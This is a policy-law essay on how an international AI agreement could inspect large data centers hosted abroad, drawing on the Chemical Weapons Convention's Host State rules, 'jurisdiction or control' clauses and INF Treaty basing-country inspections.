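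Saudi Arabia could still cut the power, though that would probably break its promise to supply the hub. Its ministers could also terminate the hub on national security grounds. If they did so lawfully, the immunities would last through the wind-down, and a three-month training run could finish in that time. The company could then take the weights home. American officials could not easily help, even if the chips came from the United States, because an export control officer would now need permission from two governments to inspect the chips.

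Saudi Arabia would have promised the members of the AI agreement access to the site and promised the guest state that nobody would enter it. Under the general law of treaties, neither promise cancels the other, because each governs Saudi Arabia's relations with the states that received it, so Saudi Arabia would have to break one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a rule for places on a member's territory that a non-member controls, but an AI agreement would need its own rule.

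### A clause to prevent the gap

The AI agreement cannot impose duties on a guest state that stays outside it, but it can limit what its members offer to guests. A suitable clause might read:

> A party may grant immunity or inviolability to a computing facility above the agreed size only if the guest state has consented in writing to inspection on the terms that apply to the host state's own facilities.

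The host would then have to put matching terms into its treaty with the guest. The guest would consent in advance to inspectors entering with a host official, and inviolability would not apply to their visit. The treaty should also let the host disconnect the power and suspend the immunities at once if the guest refused entry for more than a few days. Otherwise, the host would have no quick way to enforce its right to inspect.

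The size limit matters because Estonia's room of backup servers does not threaten an AI agreement, and few governments would store their population registers abroad if foreign inspectors could ask to see them. Even in a large hub, inspectors would mainly need to count chips and read usage logs, so the treaty could give them access to those and leave the guest's stored files inviolable. However, inspectors who suspected a breach might also want to examine model weights.

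Guest states may object that they are paying for a place that outsiders cannot enter, and some would choose a host outside the agreement. But hosts also have reason to want the clause because, as Marks points out, they are uneasy about sensitive work they cannot see. Adding it would also be much easier now, while the Saudi law is a draft and the Emirati agreements are still under discussion. A host that had already signed on Luxembourg's terms would need the guest's consent to change them, or would have to give notice and wait two years.

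## What "jurisdiction or control" means in arms control treaties

The main treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons use variations on the phrase "jurisdiction or control" to define what each member is responsible for, at home and abroad. The phrase applies to objects, such as a stock of biological agents, in some treaties and to activities or places in others.

| Treaty and clause | Wording | What the words attach to |
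|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article II, on destroying stocks | "in its possession or under its jurisdiction or control" | Objects |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV, on national laws | "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere" | Activities |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article III, on safeguards | "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere" | Activities |
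| Nuclear test ban treaties (1963 and 1996), Article I | "at any place under its jurisdiction or control" | Places |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article I, on destroying weapons and factories | what a state "owns or possesses", or what is "in any place under its jurisdiction or control" | The state's own objects, and places |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII, on national laws | "anywhere on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction" | People and companies, by place |

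Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that peaceful nuclear material does not go into weapons. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force.

If an AI agreement borrowed one of these formulas, a dispute over Case A, the US-run site in Abu Dhabi, would depend on what the clause covered. Under a clause about objects, members would argue about who controls the chips, which the United States licenses. Under a clause about activities, they would argue about who controls the training run, which the tenant starts and the American operator can stop. A clause about places would much more clearly identify the UAE as the responsible state.

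### How the chemical weapons negotiators settled on places

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) started from the biological weapons formula and changed it. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, which explained the treaty to the Senate, attributes the change to the fact that lawyers broadly agree on what it means to own or possess an object, but much less on what it means to have "jurisdiction" or "control" over one. For example, the negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent when a company it partly owns develops the agent in another member state.

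Suppose a government owned 40% of a chemical company whose foreign laboratory made a nerve agent. If that stake counted as control of the agent, the government would have to destroy something in a building it had no right to enter. If it did not, governments could hold shares in foreign weapons programmes and disclaim responsibility for the weapons. The negotiators avoided this problem by applying "jurisdiction" and "control" to the place where an object is, because international law on places was clearer.

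The wording on weapons changed between two drafts from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty. The draft in the *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) required each member to destroy weapons "in its possession or under its [jurisdiction or] control", with square brackets marking words that delegations had not agreed. The next paragraph, on weapons factories, already referred to places, and according to a footnote, the paragraph on weapons needed more discussion. The *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) referred to places in both paragraphs.

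The adopted text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects members' compliance, requires each member to destroy the chemical weapons it "owns or possesses" and any others in places under its jurisdiction or control. A member is therefore responsible for any chemical weapons on its territory, even if a foreign company owns them. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996), from the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, describes the duty to destroy weapons factories as applying "regardless of ownership".

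In the nerve agent example, the state where the laboratory is located must act. The treaty doesn't settle whether the part-owner also has a duty. The part-owner could have one if holding shares counted as owning the agent, but under ordinary company law a company's property belongs to the company, not its shareholders.

### Places that a state controls abroad

The treaty defines neither "jurisdiction" nor "control". The US government takes the full phrase to mean any place where a state has legal or physical control of activities. In its reading, "jurisdiction" includes a state's territory, the ships and aircraft on its register and, in certain cases it does not specify, the territory of another state. "Control" includes occupied territory and the state's military and government facilities abroad.

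For example, if the United States had kept chemical shells at one of its bases in Germany when the treaty took effect, it would have had to declare and destroy them. Germany would only have had to report the shells and make the "fullest efforts" to have them removed within a year. The reporting duty, in Article III, covers weapons on a member's territory that another state owns and possesses in a place under a foreign state's jurisdiction or control.

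The American list is one government's interpretation and does not bind other members. But it is fairly credible on bases, because the United States has more of them abroad than any other country and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its responsibility for them. The Italian international lawyer Gestri reached a similar view before the negotiations ended, in *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991). He noted that the draft did not define "any place under its control". He thought the phrase referred to places a state controls in fact, such as occupied territory or military bases abroad, and compared it to the wording of the 1963 test ban.

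Neither interpretation mentions a private factory owned by one of the state's companies. In all the examples of control, the state has its own soldiers or officials on site.

### What members must forbid people and companies to do

Most of the CWC's prohibitions bind governments. Article VII requires each member to extend them to private people and companies, with a different reach in three situations:

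- On its territory, and in other places under its jurisdiction such as its ships, a member must prohibit everyone from doing what the treaty forbids to states, and must attach penalties. This covers companies as well as individuals, whatever their nationality.
- In a place it controls but does not have jurisdiction over, such as occupied territory, it must not permit the forbidden activities.
- Everywhere else, it must apply its penalties to its own nationals, but only to "natural persons", which means human beings.

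The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require a member to punish its companies for what they do abroad. The US government calls this a compromise between states that wanted the treaty to reach conduct abroad and states that opposed it. It adds that a person's nationality causes fewer disputes than a company's. The OPCW's Director-General read the clause the same way in a 1998 note to member states, *Compliance with Article VII*, which describes the duty as covering natural persons "as distinct from legal persons". This interpretation is better supported than any interpretation of "control" because the limit is in the treaty's text.

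Article VII sets a minimum, and members may go further. Sweden made violations of the treaty a crime under Swedish law wherever they happen and whatever the offender's nationality. But the Director-General reported that 18 months after the treaty took effect, only 40 of its 119 members had told the OPCW what laws they had passed, and only 18 of those laws covered nationals abroad. If an AI agreement copied Article VII, American engineers in Abu Dhabi would face no penalty under it until Congress passed a law.

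The treaty also forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to break it, which narrows the limit on companies. A member must therefore forbid such help on its own territory. If executives in Seattle sent money and instructions to a forbidden factory abroad, the United States would have to penalise their conduct at home, even if a foreign subsidiary owned the factory.

### Why foreign subsidiaries fall outside

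If the subsidiary acted without help from the United States, the American government would have no duty to stop it. Gestri called the same gap in the 1991 draft a "lacuna". He warned that companies could avoid the treaty by operating in states that had not joined it. He also cited reports that companies in developing countries, particularly India, had sold large quantities of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states while under the control of Western nationals.

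Gestri distinguished between a subsidiary and a branch, which has no separate legal existence. An American company's branch in Abu Dhabi is therefore legally the American company itself. He proposed requiring each member to forbid companies incorporated under its law from taking part in prohibited activities anywhere. He expected few objections because the rule would rest on the nationality principle, but the negotiators left it out.

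A subsidiary is a separate company with its own nationality. In the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, the International Court of Justice looked at where a company was incorporated and had its registered office to decide which state could bring a claim on its behalf. By that test, a subsidiary registered in the UAE is Emirati even if Amazon or Microsoft owns all of its shares. Governments have since relied on the judgment in other kinds of disputes.

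The United States had often ignored this distinction when it imposed embargoes, and its allies had objected. In the 1960s it ordered the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying truck trailers to China. Three French directors went to a French court, which appointed an administrator to carry out the contract, and the United States dropped the matter. During the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, an American-owned company, to deliver its equipment despite the US embargo, reasoning that the company was Dutch. Gestri doubted that states that had opposed these American claims would write similar ones into a chemical weapons treaty, and the final text did not include any.

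State practice is less uniform than these cases suggest. Sweden and Denmark applied their bans on investment in South Africa to their companies' foreign subsidiaries. European competition law often treats a parent and its subsidiary as one business. In *Barcelona Traction* itself, the court accepted that the law may sometimes disregard a company's separate identity, for instance to prevent evasion of legal obligations. Gestri asked whether a chemical weapons treaty should require governments to do this, since always treating companies as separate could defeat the treaty's purpose, but he left the question open.

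Treaty drafters can choose to cover subsidiaries. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs a state sponsor to mine the international seabed. The International Seabed Authority's *Effective Control Discussion Paper 2023* (2023) quotes the rule, which covers companies that have the nationality of member states or are "effectively controlled by them or their nationals". A similar clause in an AI agreement would clearly cover an American company's Emirati subsidiary. Members could still disagree about how much ownership or influence amounts to effective control, and the paper calls for the Authority to revisit its approach to the rule.

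### The clause applied to the three cases

If an AI agreement copied the CWC, each member would have to declare large data centers in places under its jurisdiction or control, open them to inspectors, and regulate private conduct as the CWC's Article VII requires.

| Case | Who must open the site | Whose private conduct other states must prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| A: US-run site in Abu Dhabi | UAE | United States: anyone on US territory who helps, and US citizens at the site |
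| B: US-run site in Johor | Malaysia | The same for the United States; the tenant's home state: the tenant's staff at home, and its citizens abroad |
| C: locally owned site | Host state | United States: only people on US territory or US citizens who take part |

The middle column follows from the rule for the chemical industry. Under Article VI, a member must subject the relevant chemical plants on its territory to verification, even if they are foreign-owned. An American data center in Abu Dhabi would be treated like an American chemical plant there.

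In Case B, the clause would deal better with the tenant than with the operator's subsidiary. The tenant's engineers would probably start the training run over the internet from their own country's territory, so their government would have to prohibit the run and punish them, although it would have no right to enter the site in Johor. If the tenant instead opened an office in Johor and registered a Malaysian company, its home state would have to penalise only its own citizens.

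If the US Defense Department put an AI cluster in an American-run part of Al Dhafra Air Base, the United States would control the site and so would have to declare the cluster. A Saudi "private hub" that a foreign government ran for its own use would look similar. The "extended hub", which a company runs under a guest state's law, is a harder case. Under the American definition, a state can control a place by having legal control of what happens there, so a guest state whose law governs the hub could well control it. If the guest state had joined the agreement, it and Saudi Arabia might both have to answer for the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention has procedures for inspecting a facility that belongs to one state but is on another's territory.

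In Cases A and B, the host country is responsible for the site only if it has joined the agreement. If the UAE had not joined, no member would have to open the Abu Dhabi site, even though an American company ran it.

### Arguments that the home state controls the site

A member that distrusted the host state might argue that the United States controls the Abu Dhabi site anyway.

A claim that the United States controls a data center abroad might rely first on ownership, because the American parent can appoint the subsidiary's directors and tell them what to do. However, the parent's control is not the US government's control, and negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not even agree about a company that a government partly owned. The ownership argument would also apply to foreign-owned sites in the United States. The UAE has promised to invest in American data centers, and if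 owning a site meant controlling it for treaty purposes, the UAE might have to declare buildings in Texas and promise inspectors access to them, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

Remote administration is a stronger argument for US control. The operator's engineers in the United States may be able to stop any job in Abu Dhabi, and the US government can order the operator to drop a customer, much as its order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models. If control of a place means legal or physical control of the activities there, the United States seems to have a good deal of it.

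This reading would make much of Article VII pointless. If the US government's power to give orders to American companies abroad were enough for control, every office and factory they ran abroad would be under US control, and the United States would already have to prevent forbidden activities there. The negotiators would have had no reason to compromise over companies' conduct abroad. The United States also lacks the powers over the Abu Dhabi site that it has at a base. It can't guard the building, admit an inspector, or prevent the Emirati police from arresting the staff.

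The argument would be more persuasive if officials could operate the machines themselves. For example, if the chips stopped working unless a US agency renewed their authorisation every month, the agency could end a training run without asking the company. That would be much closer to physical control of the activity, though the UAE would still control the place.

Export licences provide the weakest argument for US jurisdiction or control. They give the United States legal power over the chips, which might count under a clause that covers objects, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention. But BIS cannot use the licences to turn off a machine that is already running. If a licence amounted to control, the United States would be responsible for almost every large AI data center outside China, including locally owned ones like Case C, where it has no operator to give orders to.

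The better interpretation is therefore that the host state is responsible for private data centers in all three cases. This is unsatisfactory in Case A, because the UAE would be responsible for a site that it could open to inspectors, but might be unable to obtain usage logs that the operator kept in the United States. Interpreting "control" more broadly would be a poor remedy, since each government could then claim that the other was responsible. It would be better for the agreement to separately require the home state to make its companies hand over records.

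The clause would also need careful wording for cases where the tenant is a government. Suppose a member's defence ministry secretly rented the Johor site and trained a forbidden model. If the agreement followed Article I of the CWC, the ministry's state would break the basic prohibition, which binds members wherever they act. But the site would not be a place under that state's control, so only Malaysia would have to declare it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's wording fits this situation better because it covers activities "carried out under its control anywhere". A similar clause would require the ministry's state to declare the training run, and Malaysia would still have to open the building.

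## How the Chemical Weapons Convention inspects one state's facility on another's soil

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state is usually responsible for what is on its own territory. But governments also keep military bases and other sites abroad, and inspectors may need to enter them. The treaty's Verification Annex, which governs how the OPCW carries out inspections, therefore has rules for inspecting one state's site on another state's territory.

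### The inspected state and the Host State

Part I of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, defines a "Host State" as a state whose territory contains another member's facilities that are subject to inspection. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the term. Germany is a Host State when inspectors visit an American army base there, but probably not when they visit a chemical plant there owned by an American company.

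The "Inspected State Party", or inspected state, must give the inspectors access and is responsible for the result. It is the member on whose territory, or in a place under whose jurisdiction or control, the inspection happens. If a member's facility is in a Host State, the inspected state is the member the facility belongs to. Read literally, the definition could fit both states at the American base, since it is an American facility on German territory.

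Under paragraph 19 of Part II, also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the United States would exercise the rights and carry out the duties of the inspected state for a U.S. facility in Germany. Germany would have to "facilitate" the inspection and give inspectors the support they needed to work on time. According to the U.S. government's analysis, the state whose facility is involved has the primary responsibility and authority.

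### An inspection from start to finish

If the OPCW wanted to inspect chemical weapons that the United States had declared at the German base, both governments would already have reviewed the inspectors. The OPCW sends every member a list of proposed inspectors. A member can reject anyone on the list without giving a reason, but anyone it doesn't reject within 30 days of acknowledging the list counts as accepted. Under paragraph 9, an inspector needs the approval of both Germany and the United States to work at the base. Neither government can remove someone from a team after receiving notice of the inspection, so neither can delay a visit by objecting to an inspector. Members must also issue inspectors visas in advance that last at least two years.

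The OPCW then notifies both governments at the same time, as paragraph 34 requires, of the site, the inspectors' names, and when and where they will arrive. Both governments need the notice because German border officers might otherwise not know why the inspectors had come, and the American base commander might have no orders to let them in.

Paragraph 35 requires "the inspected State Party or Host State Party" to admit the team immediately and do everything in its power to get the inspectors safely to the site. Under paragraph 36, this must happen within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Neither paragraph divides these tasks between the two states, but the division mostly follows from geography, since Germany controls the airport and the roads and the United States controls the facility's gate. The United States chooses the escorts, and Germany may add its own where appropriate.

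At the base, American staff may brief the inspectors for up to three hours. The inspectors then choose what to examine. They can read records, ask staff to take samples, and interview people with American officials present. The Americans may object to a question as irrelevant, but the inspectors can note any refusal in their report.

Germany would have far fewer rights in this process than the United States. American officials may watch every step, receive copies of the data and comment on the final report, which is confidential. Under the rules on reports, it goes to the United States and then to the OPCW's Director-General, with no mention of the Host State. Germany could therefore help with an inspection on its own soil without any right under these rules to read the findings. A government worried about a foreign military's activities in its country would want more rights than these.

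A member that suspects a breach can also request a *challenge inspection* of any place on another member's territory or under its jurisdiction or control. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *No chemical or any other weapons of mass destruction were developed*, only a three-fourths majority of the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can block the request. Part X, also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the request to name the inspected state and any Host State. It allows more time for access than the rules for ordinary inspections because the two sides may first have to negotiate the site's boundaries.

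### When one of the states has not joined

Paragraph 20 covers a member's facility in a state outside the treaty. If France had a military laboratory in such a state, it would have to take "all necessary measures" to make the inspection possible, including getting the other government to accept the inspectors. If it failed, it would have to show that it had taken those measures.

The U.S. government explains that this exception exists because the treaty can't override the rights of a state that has not joined it, so France might be unable to comply however hard it tried. France would not be in breach if it showed that it had used its best efforts to obtain consent. France would also have to ask the other government to give inspectors diplomatic immunity, because a non-member has no duty under the treaty to grant it.

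Paragraph 21 covers the opposite situation, in which a place on a member's territory is under a non-member's jurisdiction or control. If a non-member had a military base in France, France would have to take the measures required of both an inspected state and a Host State. If it couldn't get inspectors in, it would have to show that it had tried. France would still have to open its own facilities, even one inside the foreign base. It would also have to open a building owned by a non-member, or by a company from one, unless the non-member had jurisdiction or control over the place.

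The exception in paragraph 21 is narrower because the foreign government is there with the member's permission. The member could have made inspection a condition of that permission.

"All necessary measures" sounds stricter than "best efforts", the phrase in the American explanation. Neither paragraph lists the measures or gives a test for when a state has done enough. Merely writing to the foreign ministry is surely not enough, but it is much less clear whether France would have to close the foreign base. If the Director-General cannot resolve doubts about a state's compliance, he must inform the Executive Council. For challenge inspections, the state must also make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in other ways, even if a non-member keeps inspectors out.

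In the hypothetical data center hub near Riyadh, Saudi Arabia belongs to an AI agreement and the guest state does not. Under these rules, Saudi Arabia would have to open the hub to inspectors if it were an ordinary foreign-owned building. If Saudi Arabia's treaty with the guest state gave that state jurisdiction or control over the hub, Saudi Arabia would only have to take all necessary measures to open it, so it would have weakened its own duty by giving away its powers. Other members could reasonably argue that a state which promised immunity after joining the agreement had not taken all necessary measures, since it could have refused to make that promise. A clause limiting such immunities in advance would avoid this argument.

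### Whether a company's site belongs to its home state

The treaty does not define the phrase "facility or area of a State Party". According to the U.S. government's analysis, negotiators generally understood it to mean military bases and other government-owned sites, not the facilities of private companies, even those incorporated in that State Party. The state where a private facility stands is responsible for inspections of it, unless a non-member has jurisdiction or control over the place.

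The treaty's wording gives this view some support but does not settle the matter. For industry inspections, the annex defines a "facility" as a plant site, a plant or a production unit, so the word covers private property. The limit must come from the phrase "of a State Party", which most naturally means that the facility belongs to the government. The analysis is one government's account, but if the rules had made the United States responsible for American chemical plants abroad, it would have had good reason to say so.

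Routine industry inspections go through the country where the plant is located, whoever owns it. According to guidance from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, inspectors enter through Delhi and India has to take them to the chosen plant site.

The inspected state is harder to identify when a state-owned company owns the facility. For example, the UAE could be the inspected state for an Emirati state fund's data center in Texas if the site counted as government-owned. If the fund counted as an ordinary investor, the inspected state would be the United States. This matters more for AI than for chemical plants because governments and their investment funds pay for many of the largest AI data centers. A future agreement should therefore specify whether "government-owned" covers sites owned by state companies and investment funds.

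### A procedure that states have hardly used

There is no well-known case of an inspection under paragraphs 19 to 21. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years, and Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still called the process "uncharted territory". The OPCW regularly inspects weapons that Japan abandoned in China, but under separate rules.

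The Host State rules would best fit the dispute over the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Cuba has accused the United States of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention there. In a statement to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, published by the United Nations, Cuba also said it did not know whether the base held chemical weapons or materials. Both states are parties to the convention, so Cuba could request a challenge inspection, with the United States as the inspected state and itself as the Host State. No Cuban or American could serve on the inspection team. The procedure would not require Cuba to give up its claim that the United States occupies the base illegally.

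These rules are clear on paper, but they have not been used, so nobody knows how two governments that disagreed would behave once inspectors had landed. That is a reason for caution about copying them.

### Case A with the UAE as the inspected state

Suppose the UAE and the United States had both joined an AI agreement that copied these rules. A third member suspects that someone is training a forbidden model at the American-run data center in Abu Dhabi and requests a challenge inspection.

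Because a private company runs the site, the UAE would be the inspected state and there would be no Host State. The inspectorate would have to notify the UAE but not the United States, although the United States would learn of the request if it sat on the Executive Council. It would have no right to reject inspectors or send an escort, even though the building would contain many trade secrets belonging to American companies.

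The UAE would receive at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors landed. If it had declared the site, it would have to bring them to the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and let them in after a briefing and discussion of no more than three hours. With the minimum notice, they could be inside within 39 hours of the notice. If the site was undeclared, the UAE would have up to 108 hours from their arrival to let them in, so access could come five days after the notice.

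A tenant could remove evidence in the five days between notice of an inspection and access to the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state must start recording vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival. This makes sense for barrels of chemicals, but a tenant could copy model weights abroad over the internet and delete the originals without any vehicle leaving. An AI agreement would need to require the inspected state to have the operator preserve its logs and record large outgoing transfers as soon as the notice arrived.

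The UAE could handle the physical part of the inspection very well. Its officials could order the doors open, protect the team, obtain electricity records and make local technicians available for interviews. Inspectors could count the chips and check their serial numbers. The UAE would have more trouble obtaining usage logs stored in the United States, or interviews with engineers who ran the machines from Seattle. It could threaten the local subsidiary with fines or the loss of its permits, but the American parent might still refuse to help.

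Secrecy rules would cause a further problem. In a challenge inspection, the inspected state may use *managed access*, which means limiting what inspectors see to protect information unrelated to chemical weapons. For example, the state may cover electronic equipment and log off computers. These measures may hide little that inspectors need at a chemical plant, but at a data center they would hide most of the evidence. The UAE would still have to make every reasonable effort to show that the covered machines had nothing to do with the suspected breach, which would be difficult without the machines' logs. An AI agreement should therefore list the records that inspectors may always see, such as how many chips each job used and for how long.

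### Case A with the United States as the inspected state

The United States could be the inspected state only if the agreement treated a company's foreign site as a facility of the company's home state, or if the US government owned the data center. The UAE would then be the Host State. Both would receive notice at the same time, and both would have to approve the inspectors, so the United States might reject Chinese inspectors and the UAE might reject Iranian ones.

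The American government could make the parent company hand over usage logs, identify the tenant and make its engineers available for interviews. Congress would first have to pass a law allowing this, since the CLOUD Act's stronger powers require a criminal investigation. The inspected state may consider its constitutional limits on searches when it grants access, so the operator could raise objections under American law that it could not raise against the UAE.

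American officials could not admit the inspection team at Abu Dhabi airport or order a local landlord to unlock the building. The UAE would have a duty to facilitate the inspection and would break the agreement if it refused. The United States could still be formally responsible for access that only the UAE could give. Paragraphs 20 and 21 excuse a state that has taken all necessary measures, but paragraph 19, which applies when both states are members, does not.

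| What inspectors need | UAE as inspected state | United States as inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the country and building | Can order it | Depends on the UAE |
| Chip count | Can provide it | Can provide company records, but a physical count depends on the UAE |
| Logs kept in the United States | Depends on the operator | Can order them, with a new law |
| Interviews with engineers in the United States | Depends on the operator | Can arrange them, with a new law |
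| Preservation of logs and files | Can order the local subsidiary | Can order the parent, with a new law |

Large campuses would make the American version even harder. The perimeter in a challenge request cannot cut through an existing security fence. If one fence in Abu Dhabi enclosed a hall run by Oracle and another run by G42, the inspection site would have to include both. The United States would then have to arrange access to G42's machines, although it might have no power over the company beyond its export rules.

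## How Soviet inspectors gained access to US missile bases in Western Europe

Governments have hardly used the Chemical Weapons Convention's Host State rules, but Soviet and later Russian inspectors visited American bases in other countries for years. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and allowed each to inspect the other. Only those two states were parties, but the American missile bases in Europe were in Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

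Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* lists nine American missile bases and three support sites in these countries and counts 457 missiles there in November 1987. The Soviet Union had wanted more parties to the treaty so that it would also bind West Germany, which had its own shorter-range missiles. The United States insisted on a two-party treaty to keep strategic questions under national control. Chancellor Helmut Kohl then promised that West Germany would destroy its missiles unilaterally, but the treaty's inspectors had no right to check that it did.

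### The agreement and the notes

In the treaty text at the Reagan Library (1987), a "basing country" is any other state where either party had kept these missiles or their launchers. Neither party could give the other's inspectors the right to enter such a country, so the United States signed a separate agreement with the five West European basing countries in Brussels on 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty was signed.

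Under that agreement, which appears in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991), the five countries consented to Soviet inspections on their territory and promised to help the United States carry out its treaty duties there. They took on no other treaty duties without their specific consent. The United States remained "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for its own facilities in the five countries.

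The basing countries also exchanged diplomatic notes directly with Moscow. On 21 December the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, offered the Soviet Union inspection rights if it promised that its officials would strictly follow the treaty's inspection protocol. The Soviet ambassador made the promise the same day. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991) also preserved Britain's power to enforce its own laws, except where the protocol specifically provided otherwise. A minister told Parliament that the notes would "safeguard our sovereignty and security", according to Hansard. They gave Britain a claim against Moscow if a Soviet inspector broke the rules. Without them, it could only have asked Washington to complain.

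If Belgium had turned back a Soviet team at Brussels airport, it would have broken its promises to both the Soviet Union and the United States, and the United States would still have been responsible to the Soviet Union for the missed inspection. The basing agreement did not excuse the United States if a host country refused entry, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention makes some allowance for a member whose site is in a non-member state.

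In return, the United States had to get the hosts' consent before accepting changes to the inspection rules that directly affected them, and had to use its own treaty rights to defend theirs when they asked. The agreement ran for 13 years and had no withdrawal clause.

### What the inspectors could do

The Soviet Union gave the United States a list of up to 200 proposed inspectors, which the United States passed to the basing countries. Each country had 15 days to object to a person on the list, but only if that person had committed a crime on its territory or in the United States, or had been convicted or expelled by either state. Expulsion was the most useful ground, since governments often send suspected spies home without trying them. If a country objected, the United States had to block that person. A Host State under the Chemical Weapons Convention can reject an inspector without any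 such grounds.

Host countries issued visas valid for at least two years. Inspectors had much the same immunity as diplomats, so the host could not arrest or prosecute them, and their papers and aircraft were inviolable. They still had to obey local law. If a host decided that an inspector had broken the rules, it told the United States, and the Soviet Union had to remove the inspector from its list. If the Soviet Union refused, the host could stop recognising the inspector's immunity.

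The timetable for a short-notice inspection was tight:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| At least 16 hours before landing | The Soviet Union notified the United States, which told the host at once |
| Within 90 minutes of receiving the flight plan | The host approved the flight |
| 4 to 24 hours after landing | The inspectors named the site they wanted to see |
| Within an hour of that | The United States stopped missiles and launchers from leaving the site |
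| Within nine hours of naming the site | The inspectors arrived there |
| The next 24 hours, or up to 32 by agreement | They carried out the inspection |

The host country might not learn which base the inspectors had chosen until an hour before they left the airport, so few people could warn the base. The inspectors usually had few bases to choose from anyway. In Britain, according to Hansard, they could inspect only the American facilities at two air bases, Greenham Common and Molesworth.

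American officials escorted the Soviet team. The host country could add its own representative, chose the route, helped examine the inspectors' equipment and could ask for a briefing afterwards. These rights are better than a Host State's under the chemical weapons rules, but host countries could not inspect anything in return. According to the copy of the protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors had to be citizens of the party that sent them, so no British or Belgian officer could join an American team in the Soviet Union.

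Inspectors could go anywhere within the agreed boundaries of a base, but they could look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it was big enough to hold one of the banned items. They could measure anything smaller from the outside. Only the escorts could take photographs, using the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a copy. If the escorts could not clear up a question on the spot, the inspectors wrote it into a joint report. The inspectors left it to governments to decide whether the United States had complied.

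### Approval in Belgium

Each basing country had to approve the agreement under its own constitution. The Belgian government submitted it to parliament on 14 June 1988, two weeks after it had entered into force, along with notes that Belgium and the Soviet Union had exchanged in February. In the approval bill, *Wetsontwerp houdende goedkeuring van volgende Internationale Akten* (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, 1988), the government explained that Moscow would send its requests straight to Washington because Soviet inspectors would visit only sites under American control, the air base at Florennes and a repair facility at Gosselies. It added that Belgium would make the visits possible but had no interest in being drawn into disputes between the two powers.

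Belgium was not a party to the INF Treaty, but its promises to Moscow referred to that treaty for their content. International agreements bound individual Belgians only once the government had published them, so Belgium's Council of State, which advises on draft laws, wanted the treaty's inspection article and the rules on immunities printed in the official gazette. The foreign minister's representative agreed.

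At Florennes, this mattered mostly for Belgian officials and for anyone with a legal claim against an inspector, because American officers could open the base on orders from Washington. It would matter much more at a private data center, where the host government might have to compel a landlord or a local operator to let inspectors in.

### East Germany and Czechoslovakia

The Soviet Union also had to arrange inspections of its missile bases in allied countries. Richter counts six such bases in East Germany and one in Czechoslovakia, with a total of 146 shorter-range missiles. Moscow made bilateral agreements with both governments, and American inspectors entered through airports near Leipzig and in Prague. When an American team visited the former base at Hranice in Czechoslovakia in July 1988, Czechoslovak representatives joined the Soviet escorts.

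These cases are weaker evidence than the Western ones about whether a host would agree freely, because both governments depended heavily on Moscow and had Soviet troops on their territory. After unification in October 1990, Germany contained former Soviet and American bases, so its verification agency had to escort Soviet inspectors to some sites and American inspectors to others.

### How the inspections went

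The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency to run its inspections and escort the Soviet teams. The agency's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), describes an office in Frankfurt that could supply escorts for all five basing countries. The host countries set up new units in their armed forces and ministries, and Richter considers the burden on them considerable.

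In July and August 1988, both powers checked each other's declared numbers at almost every site. Soviet inspectors made 31 of these first visits in the United States and Western Europe. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The quota covered all of a party's sites combined, so the Belgian government could not predict how many inspections would take place in Belgium. The first Soviet team to make a short-notice inspection landed near Frankfurt in September 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base*.

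In Britain, Soviet inspectors carried out eight inspections on five visits between August 1988 and May 1990, according to a list in Hansard (1990). The German verification centre recorded 74 inspections at 12 sites between 1989 and 1998. That figure leaves out the busy summer of 1988 and appears to include American visits to former Soviet bases in the east. By the end of May 1991, Soviet teams had made about 230 inspections worldwide, including those in the United States.

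Richter reports no major problems with the short-notice inspections. The two powers did have a serious dispute at Votkinsk in Russia, where the treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside a missile factory and monitor its gates. The factory had stopped making a banned missile, the SS-20, but it still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar second stage. The Americans installed an X-ray machine to tell the two missiles apart. In February 1989 Soviet officials objected to how it stored images on tape, its operating procedures and its radiation safety. In March they refused to let it scan three railcars.

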